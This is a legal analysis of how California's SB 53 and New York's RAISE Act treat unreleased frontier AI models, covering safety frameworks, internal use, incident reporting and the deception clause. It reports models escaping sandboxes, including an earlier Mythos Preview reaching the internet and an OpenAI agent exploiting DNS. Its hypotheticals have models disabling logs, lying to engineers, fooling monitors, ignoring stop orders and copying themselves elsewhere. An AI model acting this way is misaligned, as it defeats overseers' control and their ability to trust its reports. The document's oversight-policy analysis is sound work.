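Anthropic continued to disclose problems with earlier versions after SB 53 took effect. Its card for Mythos Preview describes a test of an earlier version that the company was already using internally. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher running the test. The model got onto the open internet from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services, and the researcher received the message.

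The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported involved earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic considered the final model "greatly improved" but did not claim that the reckless and deceptive behavior had disappeared completely. It had also introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use a model more broadly as an agent that carries out tasks on its own. A report limited to the final model could have omitted most of the severe incidents, although they were evidently relevant to how the company managed its models.

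Some reports from later in 2026 contain new evidence about risk, but they mainly cover the released model. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior "low", up from "very low". Recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for the 5.2 models includes capability tests by the evaluation group METR and an update on alignment risk. Google's Argon report has chapters on outside testing, cheating, and whether the model deliberately underperforms.

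None of these chapters is specifically about dropped versions. A developer may include results from an earlier checkpoint in such a chapter, but neither law requires it to state which version its testers used. California's legislature encourages developers to match or exceed "industry best practices" in their transparency reports. Those practices could include describing the checkpoints that behaved badly. New York's legislature did not copy that provision.

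## Do the published safety frameworks cover models that are never released?

Unlike the transparency report, the frontier AI framework must cover models that are never deployed. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", so a model trained with 3×10^26 operations is covered even if the developer shelves it.

A framework sets out a company's general rules, so it gives the public little information about particular models. It might state that the company encrypts all its unreleased weights without disclosing how many abandoned models the company has. How much the rules protect people depends on what the company chose to promise and on the meaning of a few words that neither legislature defined.

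### What the framework must cover

Both laws list the same ten topics. The framework must describe how the developer:

1. takes account of national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them;
3. reduces the risks that those tests reveal;
4. reviews the tests and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
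5. uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. secures "unreleased model weights" against tampering or theft by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. makes sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

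The rule on review covers extensive internal use as well as deployment. If a company wants 2,000 engineers to work with a new model in January and plans to release it in September, its framework must describe a review for the January decision too. Shelving a model is neither deployment nor use, so the framework does not have to describe a review of that decision.

The rule on weights matters most for a shelved model, because a thief could still run the stored file years later. It also covers models that customers use but whose weights are unreleased, since a company can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers.

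Incident response and the last topic, internal use, both apply to any frontier model, released or not. A coding model that switched off the logs of its actions while staff were using it would be getting around oversight in the sense the legislators seem to have meant.

### Does testing count as "internal use"?

A developer could argue that testing is not internal use, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities. On this view, training and testing are part of development, and use begins when staff give the model real work.

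The definition of "deploy", which covers access "for use", suggests otherwise, at least for testing. The legislature would hardly have needed an exception for evaluators unless evaluating a model counted as using it. But legislators sometimes add exceptions just to be safe, so the argument isn't conclusive.

Models have gotten around controls in training and testing as well as in staff use. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved searching for information sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. The July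 attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test. SB 53 did not cover that attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If "internal use" meant only staff work, a framework could address that topic without covering incidents like these in training or testing.

Testing therefore probably counts as internal use, particularly in California, where courts must read the law liberally. Early training probably does not, because the developer is adjusting the weights and nobody is asking the model to do a job. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning counts, because the model carries out tasks, sometimes with real tools, but the purpose is still to develop it.

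The table applies three possible meanings to a model that a large developer trains, tests for two weeks and then shelves. It shows when the framework's rules on internal use would have to cover the model.

| Meaning of "internal use" | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks of tests | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff work only | No | No | No |
| Staff work and tests | No | Yes | No |
| Any task the model carries out | Yes | Yes | No |

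If "internal use" means only ordinary staff work, this model is never used internally. However the term is defined, its developer must still protect the weights and be ready to respond to an incident while the model is in storage.

### How much use is "extensive"?

A framework has to describe a review only for the decision to use a model "extensively". The separate rule on risk from internal use has no such limit, so the framework must address the risks of even slight use.

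Neither law defines how much use is extensive. Daily use by 2,000 engineers surely qualifies, and one afternoon's use by five researchers surely doesn't. For cases in between, the answer depends on what is counted. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A project like that might need only a small team, so it would be slight use if measured by staff but very extensive use if measured by the work the model does. The law's wording favors counting the work, since "extensively" describes how the company uses the model, with no mention of employees.

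Companies also tend to adopt a model gradually. A company might give it to 20 people in the first week, 200 in the second and 2,000 in the third without ever deciding to use it extensively. A framework could solve this by setting a threshold, such as 100 users, which the company would then have to follow.

A developer may put millions of questions to a model in two weeks of testing, which is extensive use by most measures. If that use required a prior review of the model's risk assessments, the developer would have to review the test results before running the tests. The most sensible reading is probably that testing counts as internal use, so the framework must address its risks, but that ordinary testing is not the "extensive" use that requires a prior review. Under that reading, a model that a company tests and then shelves would never trigger the review.

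Light use can still reveal serious problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff found new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. A review required only before extensive use could have come too late to catch those failures.

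### Companies must keep their promises but can choose what to promise

A large developer must comply with its own framework or risk a penalty, but neither law sets a minimum level of safety that the company has to promise.

Suppose one company's framework bars employees from working with a new frontier model until a safety committee has approved it in writing, while another's says that the company considers the risks of internal use "as appropriate". If both companies give a new model to their whole engineering staff without review, the first has broken the law, but the second can argue that it hasn't, even though the danger is the same. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

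A framework that left out internal use would not comply, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. A single vague paragraph on the topic is harder to challenge in California, where the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law.

The New York State Senate's text is more demanding because it uses the words "in detail" and "handles". California's "approaches" can mean a general attitude, but "handles" suggests what the company actually does. For example, a company might write that it "takes a risk-based approach to internal use". That may be enough for California, but for New York the company would probably have to explain who makes the decision, which tests they look at and what happens if the model fails them.

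More detail would make violations easier to identify, because a promise to run four named tests before staff use a model is easier to check than a promise to take care. But it would not make a weak procedure unlawful. A company might satisfy New York's law by describing in detail how one manager spends ten minutes approving each model.

### What OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet SB 53, but the framework's scope is narrower than the statute might suggest. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to models used internally only "in some cases", and then only to risks from a model circumventing oversight.

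The California Legislature required more than that. Developers must address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of circumvention, so there must be other internal risks to address. One is that an employee uses an unreleased model to design a pathogen. The model would be obeying its user without circumventing anything. OpenAI can reply that other parts of its framework address this risk through staff screening and training, restricted access to unreleased models, and monitoring for unusual activity. It can also argue that a duty to describe its approach leaves it free to assess internal models selectively. A court might accept this, but the scope statement is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the framework apply to all the company's frontier models.

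In another passage, the framework says OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)" if the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not explain when this approval step applies or how much internal use requires it. The timing is also loose, since risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, while the promised evaluations come "before deployment".

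The promises about weights are firmer and apply directly to a shelved model. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access to them, for example by requiring approval from several people. It also runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". The requirement therefore covers models that OpenAI never intends to release.

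This promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run.

It is less clear whether SB 53 makes the Preparedness Framework binding. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go "beyond current legal requirements", and says that the Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. But the statute defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as the developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would answer that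 the Governance Framework expressly says it is the one California requires.

### OpenAI's November 2026 rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers models inside the company in more detail. It divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞.

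During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce. It relies mainly on isolation at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

Internal deployment starts when staff use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. The model may then have access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, testers check how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor. They look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see what the new model tends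 to do. OpenAI also installs filters meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up the same way as for the public.

These rules offer a workable alternative to the word "extensively". OpenAI requires a review for internal deployment before a model leaves isolation, so even a small group of staff would need the review before using it on the company's real systems. But a team could run thousands of agents inside the isolated environment without triggering the review, because that would count as research.

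The table brings together what the three OpenAI documents promise at each point.

| Where the model is | What OpenAI promises | What it promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| In training or testing | Isolation and monitoring; extra safeguards at the Critical threshold | No report on the model |
| About to go to staff | A safety review, with tests of its behavior and of how easy it is to monitor | No report on the model |
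| Shelved | Encrypted weights and controlled access | No report on the model |
| About to go to the public | More tests, including outside tests for the most capable models | A system card |

OpenAI promises to investigate any failure of its safeguards, even one that harmed nobody, and to disclose it outside the company where that is possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement. The public could therefore learn about an unreleased model that misbehaved, but might not learn about one that OpenAI shelved because it did dangerously well on a test of weapons capabilities, since no safeguard would have failed.

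The legal force of the November rules is uncertain for the same reason as that of the Preparedness Framework. If the rules materially change OpenAI's frontier AI framework, OpenAI must publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which would mean by 18 December for a change made on 18 November. Even if the rules are not part of the framework, the ban on misleading statements applies. OpenAI could not lawfully claim in public to review every model before staff use it if it knew it was skipping the reviews, but it could probably stop the reviews later and disclose that it had.

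In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still writing a framework to turn that idea into fixed practice.

Other developers make some similar commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* analyzes the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The shared elements include protecting model weights and stopping deployment plans if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. A commitment to stop deployment may explain why a model was never released, but it does not settle whether the company's staff can keep using it.

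If a company commits in its framework to a review like Anthropic's 24-hour one for Mythos Preview, skipping that review is a violation. If the company mentions the review only in a system card, it can more easily drop it for the next model.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 more than once. An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Midas read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards for the model because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported keeping its commitment and clarified that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work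 alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The September allegation was about the newer Governance Framework, which describes three tiers of risk in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Midas counted at least three violations during the year. It especially criticized the lack of an assessment for loss of control, which it said the Preparedness Framework did not cover either.

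OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. No finding for or against the company is publicly known.

The Governance Framework partly supports each side. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it room to leave some tiers out. It also warned that its work on harmful manipulation was at an early stage and that monitoring after release might suit that risk better than testing beforehand, so the missing tier for that risk is easy to defend. The missing summary of results for loss of control is harder to defend, because the framework says that OpenAI "currently" estimates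 the severity and probability of that risk. Most of its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory", but this does not explain why there is no summary at all.

All three models were public, so Midas could compare OpenAI's framework with their system cards. A shelved model has no system card, so nobody outside the company could check in the same way whether OpenAI had done the assessments its framework required before internal use. The state might find out about a skipped assessment through the confidential internal-use summaries, or an employee might report it.

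### Can a developer simply rewrite its promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to" the companies to choose their rules. The companies can also change those rules at any time without anyone's approval, and the reasons they publish for a change do not have to be good.

A company could use the 30 days it has to publish a framework change to get around a promise about an unreleased model. Suppose its framework requires a safety review before any employee uses a new model. The company removes the requirement on 1 March, gives a new model to its engineers on 2 March, and publishes the change on 31 March, the last day allowed. For most of that month, the published framework would contain a promise the company had already dropped. The attorney general could argue that the published version stays binding until the company replaces it, or that leaving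 the old text online was misleading. The statutes don't clearly settle either point.

Rewriting a framework can also improve it. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was revising its safety rules and tightening the controls on its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A law that held companies to their original promises would have made those changes harder.

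The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the flexible approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This argument has some merit, because a company that weakens its framework has to do so in public and give its reasons, which customers, journalists and legislators can criticize. A later change also would not normally excuse an earlier violation. If the company in the example had given the model to its engineers on 2 March and removed the requirement only on 10 March, it would have broken a promise still in force, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for the eight days in between.

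To win that case, the attorney general would need to know when the engineers got the model. That date is usually public for a released model, but if the model stays inside the company, the evidence would have to come from the company's records or from someone who works there.

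## Which incidents must be reported when the model is unreleased?

Companies write their own safety frameworks, but they don't choose which incidents to report. Both legislatures set a fixed list, and every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" involving any of its frontier models. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
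- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically. The definition describes four kinds of incident, and none of the descriptions mentions deployment. A thief can steal an unreleased model's weights from storage, and a developer can lose control of the model during its first test.

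Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that must be reported before anyone is harmed, and it must also meet several other conditions. An earlier version of California's bill covered more incidents, but amendments in September 2025 limited some categories to events that cause harm, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

### Does the duty cover models that were never deployed?

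Neither legislature stated outright that developers must report incidents involving unreleased models, but much of the wording suggests they must. The most direct evidence is that both states' reporting forms must include whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model", so the legislators clearly expected some incidents to happen inside the company. This doesn't quite prove that the laws cover unreleased models, because a company's staff also use its released models.

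SB 53's duty to report incidents applies whether or not the model has been deployed. A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its ...", and whether a model is a frontier model depends only on how the developer trained it. The California Legislature made deployment a condition of the rule on transparency reports, but not of the rule on incidents.

The definition of catastrophic risk also supports applying the reporting duty to unreleased models, because it covers risks from a model's "development" and "storage". If such a risk materializes while a model is in storage, the harm would be a critical safety incident. The evaluation exception, which excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, also suggests that the duty covers unreleased models. Developers do much of this testing before release, so the exception would apply to far fewer cases if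 the duty covered only deployed models.

California courts must also construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. New York's law has no equivalent clause, but its scope section covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. Development alone is therefore enough to bring a model under the law.

The main evidence on the other side comes from the findings, where a legislature explains why it is passing a law. California's legislature found that incident reporting systems make it possible to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps that phrase and changes only the words around it. A developer could argue that both legislatures had released products in mind.

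That argument is weak. Legislative findings explain a law but don't impose or remove duties, and courts normally turn to them when the rules are unclear. This finding also describes one benefit of incident reporting without excluding others. In another finding, both legislatures wrote that timely reports help the government when "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models, which often happens during training.

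In the findings, legislators may have used "post-deployment" in the engineers' broader sense, which includes internal use, rather than in its narrow legal sense. California's definition of "deploy" applies only within the new chapter of its code, and New York's applies only within the new article. The findings are outside both.

The stronger reading is therefore that both laws cover incidents involving unreleased models, though no court has ruled on the question. In August, a Cal OES official told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That reason would have applied equally to a released model, but the statement doesn't settle whether the laws cover unreleased ones, because one of the models in the attack was already public.

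### Stolen weights

A developer must report a theft of model weights when it results in death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. This threshold is much lower than the one for catastrophic risk.

Neither law requires a developer to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights until somebody is hurt as a result, even if the model gives expert help with biological weapons. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a shelved model in January and the company finds out the next morning. The company doesn't have to tell the state at that point. If the thief uses the model in April to disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies as a result, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and the company has to report it if it learns of the connection. It might never learn, because its records don't show what a thief does with a copy on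 private servers.

Property damage alone doesn't make a theft of weights reportable. If the thief had used the model to steal $200 million from bank customers, the developer would not have to report the theft of its weights, even if investigators had clearly traced the crime to the stolen model.

The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include stolen weights that lead to "damage to, or loss of, property", but that definition only helps decide which employees the law protects. The definition that governs reporting leaves property out. Since California's legislators evidently considered property damage and included it in only one definition, a court would probably not read it into the reporting duty.

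### Does property damage have to reach $1 billion?

Property damage can still count as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It is unclear how much damage this requires.

Suppose a model that only staff use breaks into a cloud company's systems while unsupervised and destroys data worth $300 million. The developer knew that such an attack could destroy data worth $2 billion. It could still argue that it has nothing to report, because a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than $1 billion in damage and so materializes only when the damage passes that amount.

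The attorney general could reply that the legislature required only "harm" and did not repeat the $1 billion figure. On this view, the dangerous event the developer had foreseen did happen, and harm resulted. California's rule of liberal construction supports this argument, as does the legislature's wish to learn about "emerging" risks. Under the developer's reading, the state would receive a report only after a disaster it would surely have heard about anyway.

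The developer's reading is still more natural, because people don't usually say that a risk of losing $1 billion has materialized when the loss is $300 million. Arnold and Llerena also appear to read the clause this way, since they put the required harm at up to 50 deaths or $1 billion. The attorney general's reading has a better chance in California than in New York, which has no liberal-construction clause.

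Even very large losses can fall outside the definition:

- A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. If an attack causes $80 million of damage to a company's systems and investors then wipe $3 billion off its market value, the total is $80 million.
- A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. If a model did $2 billion of damage in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the damage would not be harm from a catastrophic risk.
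- A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If an employee directed an unreleased model through every step of an attack, even $2 billion of damage would apparently not qualify. It would make no difference that the employee was acting against the company's orders, unless the model had also evaded the company's control.

### What is "loss of control"?

Neither legislature defined "loss of control", although that category best describes what many people fear from advanced AI. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, which links to California's reporting portal, doesn't explain the term either.

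Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to operate a robot arm in its laboratory. An engineer orders the model to stop, but it keeps the arm moving for 90 seconds, until somebody cuts the power. During that time the arm breaks a technician's wrist. The injury clearly qualifies, even though the technician works for the company, but whether the company lost control of the model depends on how "loss of control" is defined.

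The developer did not lose control if that means being unable to stop a model by any method, because cutting the power worked. It did lose control if the model only has to stop obeying its developer for a time. An even broader definition, covering any harmful action the developer didn't intend, would include an arm that misjudged a distance when no one had ordered it to stop. Almost every accident would then count as a loss of control.

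The middle definition seems best, because the strict one would exclude nearly everything short of a permanent escape and the broad one would leave the word "control" with little meaning. The statutes give only limited guidance. In defining catastrophic risk, both statutes use the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests a model that actively gets away. For incidents they use the more neutral "loss of control", so that phrase probably also covers a model that ignores an order because of a fault.

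California's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Only loss of control fits naturally under malfunctions, so that phrase probably refers to a fault in the model itself rather than to its theft. New York's version omits these examples.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the time and effort needed to regain control are especially important in deciding whether a company lost it. In the laboratory, that would mean asking why the order to stop failed, whether the engineer tried anything else, and how quickly somebody could reach the power switch. A company can answer these questions only by investigating. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the reporting rules is therefore that a developer may need the information a report is supposed to provide before it can tell whether a report is due.

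### Escapes that injure nobody

Even a complete loss of control isn't reportable on that ground if nobody is hurt. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto another company's servers and runs there for a month despite its developer's attempts to shut it down, injuring no one and doing little damage. The developer could have to report the escape only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

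The table applies the rules to six events. The developer has never released any of the models, and none of them deceived it.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| A thief uses copied weights to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes |
| A model runs on another company's servers for a month, and nobody is hurt | No |
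| A model ignores an order to stop, and a robot arm breaks a technician's wrist | Yes, if this counts as loss of control |
| A model acting alone destroys $300 million of data | Probably not |
| A model acting alone destroys $2 billion of data in a foreseeable way | Yes |

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. More generally, they would require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. This broader rule would cover the month-long escape, but it would be harder to apply, because a developer can usually tell whether somebody has been injured but would have to guess what officials would find surprising. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting regulators spell out the details and change them over time.

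The RAISE Act gives DIGIT direct rulemaking power, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists as one of the main differences between the two laws. DIGIT could perhaps use that power to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody, without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES has no comparable power. SB 53 lets it make regulations on incident reporting only to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's own, so California would probably need a new law to require such reports. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the state's remaining tasks.

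### How quickly must a developer report?

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. New York gives it 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

New York's deadline is shorter than California's, and a company can't delay its start by putting off a formal conclusion, because the 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to justify believing that an incident occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument. A company might know on 1 March that somebody was hurt, suspect its model on 5 March, and confirm the suspicion on 20 March. It could claim that it discovered the incident only on 20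 March, making its report due on 4 April, while the attorney general might say that the 15 days started on 5 March. In New York, the start date would depend on how strong the evidence was on each date.

Such delays are realistic. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI took about ten days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own testing, and did so only after staff found evidence in system logs.

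Both states set a shorter deadline when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. This notice is probably required in addition to the ordinary report, since it can go to a different agency.

Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights isn't one until somebody has been hurt. If a thief steals an unreleased model and threatens to use it to attack a hospital the next day, neither law would require the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws might require them to.

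The report can be very short. The form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Neither legislature required the form to ask which model was involved or whether the company had released it. If a thief took the weights of a shelved model, the developer could truthfully answer that the incident was not associated with internal use, and the state might not realize that the model had never been released.

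### An old log and a shelved model

A developer may discover an incident long after it has stopped using the model. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, partly at an office in New York. In February 2027 it spends two weeks testing whether the model can run chemistry experiments with automated equipment. During the tests, a heater stays on too long and burns a technician's hand, and everybody blames a faulty switch. The company decides that the model is too expensive to run and puts the weights into storage on 1 March.

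At 3 p.m. on 10 September, an engineer looking for something else in the logs finds that the switch had worked. The model had received an order to turn the heater off but kept sending power until the test ended. The time in the log matches the time of the injury. Four days later, the company's safety team formally concludes that the model caused the burn.

If ignoring the order counts as loss of control, the company has a critical safety incident to report. It had not "discovered" the incident in February, because it knew about the burn but had no reason to suspect the model. The deadlines therefore run from September:

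| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | The engineer finds the log on 10 September | 3 p.m. on 13 September |
| California's 15 days, if the log counts as discovery | The engineer finds the log on 10 September | 25 September |
| California's 15 days, if only confirmation counts as discovery | The safety team reaches its conclusion on 14 September | 29 September |

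If the company waits for its safety team to finish, it will miss New York's deadline. The log alone is probably enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, since it records both the ignored order and the matching time. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because a model in storage poses no imminent danger. It would apply if the company had a second copy still running and operating heaters.

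Shelving the model in March doesn't end the duty to report, because the model is still a frontier model and the company is still a frontier developer. The deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident or reasonably believes one occurred, and neither law exempts old incidents. Deleting the weights probably wouldn't end the duty either, because the incident involved the company's model when it happened, though the company could argue that a deleted model is no longer one of "its" frontier models.

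The company has a slightly better argument under New York's scope section, which covers models that "are" developed, deployed or operating in the state, because a shelved model isn't operating anywhere. The argument fails in this example because the company developed the model partly in New York. It would be stronger if the company had trained the model entirely in Texas and only run the tests in New York. Even then, the more sensible view is that the law applies because the model was operating in the state when the technician was hurt. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting an accident by switching the model off.

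If the burn had happened in November 2026, before New York's law took effect, the company could also argue that the law doesn't apply to earlier events. New York could answer that the duty to report arose only when the engineer found the log in September 2027, after the law took effect, so the state was regulating what the company did in 2027. New York's legislature didn't address this case. California wouldn't have this problem, because SB 53 was in force throughout 2026.

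Neither law imposes a general duty on developers to keep a shelved model's logs or search them for old accidents, although a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. If the company had promised in its framework to keep test logs for two years, deleting them in March would have been a violation. Without such a promise, it could have deleted them when it shelved the model, and the burn would still have been blamed on a switch.

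## When must a developer report that an unreleased model deceived it?

Deception by the model is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, so it is the one most likely to apply to a model that its developer tests and then abandons.

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has five parts, and an incident has to meet all of them:

- a frontier model is involved;
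- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior";
- the manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's clause is the same. Neither legislature defined "deceptive techniques", "subvert", "monitoring" or "evaluation", and no court has interpreted the clause.

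### Which model, and whose controls?

The clause covers any frontier model, released or not. A model trained with 8×10^25 operations is outside it, however skilled a liar it is.

The clause also requires that the model deceive its own developer. It does not apply if a bank uses another company's model and the model tricks the bank's auditors. This limit seldom matters for an unreleased model, because usually only the developer's staff work with it. The clause is harder to apply when outsiders evaluate the model. If a safety group runs an unreleased model on the group's own computers and finds that it fooled the group's monitoring, the developer could argue that the model did not deceive the developer. That argument is weaker if the developer hired the group and relies on its findings.

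The legislatures described the other three kinds of incident as events, such as a theft or a loss of control, but described this one as "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques". Read literally, this wording makes the model itself the incident, which allows a developer or a court to consider its deceptions together. Forty small deceptions over two weeks might together show a serious risk even if none of them would do so alone.

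### What is a deceptive technique?

Lying to an employee, falsifying a record and disguising one action as another are plainly deceptive, but disobedience alone is not. If a model turns off a log of its actions against orders and tells the engineer it has done so, it has gotten around a control without deceiving anyone. The developer's framework must address the risk of models getting around controls, but in this case the developer has no deception to report.

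Silence is harder to classify as deception. A model that turns off the log without mentioning it has perhaps only failed to volunteer information. But if the engineer had asked for a list of every change and the model left that one out, the omission would be deception in the ordinary sense.

A false statement does not count as deception if the model made it by mistake. Models often make false statements because they misread something, and a model that wrongly reports that a safety check passed may have misunderstood the result.

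### Does the model have to intend it?

The clause covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which could mean deception intended to subvert them or deception that does subvert them. The first reading includes failed attempts but excludes deception that subverts controls unintentionally.

| Meaning of "to subvert" | A false report disables monitoring, but nothing suggests that was its aim | A trick aimed at the monitor fails at once |
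|---|---|---|
| In order to subvert | Not covered | Covered |
| With the result of subverting | Covered | Not covered |

Purpose is the more natural meaning, but it is harder to prove because a model cannot testify. Researchers can often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, though that record may be incomplete.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers conduct that would be a crime such as theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", which avoids the question of whether a model can have criminal intent. A court could treat deception the same way, by asking whether people would conclude that an employee who behaved as the model did was trying to escape supervision. Useful evidence would include whether the model mentioned the monitor in its reasoning, tried again after failing, and behaved differently when it appeared to be unwatched.

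On this approach, a model that fools a monitor because the monitor slows down its work is using deception to subvert monitoring, even if its only aim is to finish the task.

The order of events can matter too. Suppose a model openly disables a monitor on Monday, then lies about it when an engineer asks on Tuesday. The better view is that the lie subverted the monitoring from Tuesday onward, because it kept the engineer from switching the monitor back on. The developer could argue that the lie subverted nothing because the monitor was already off, and that argument would be much stronger if somebody had restored the monitor before the model lied.

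### Does fooling an automated monitor count?

A lawyer could argue that a model that fools only an automated monitor has not used deception "against the frontier developer", because a developer is a company or a person and the monitor is neither.

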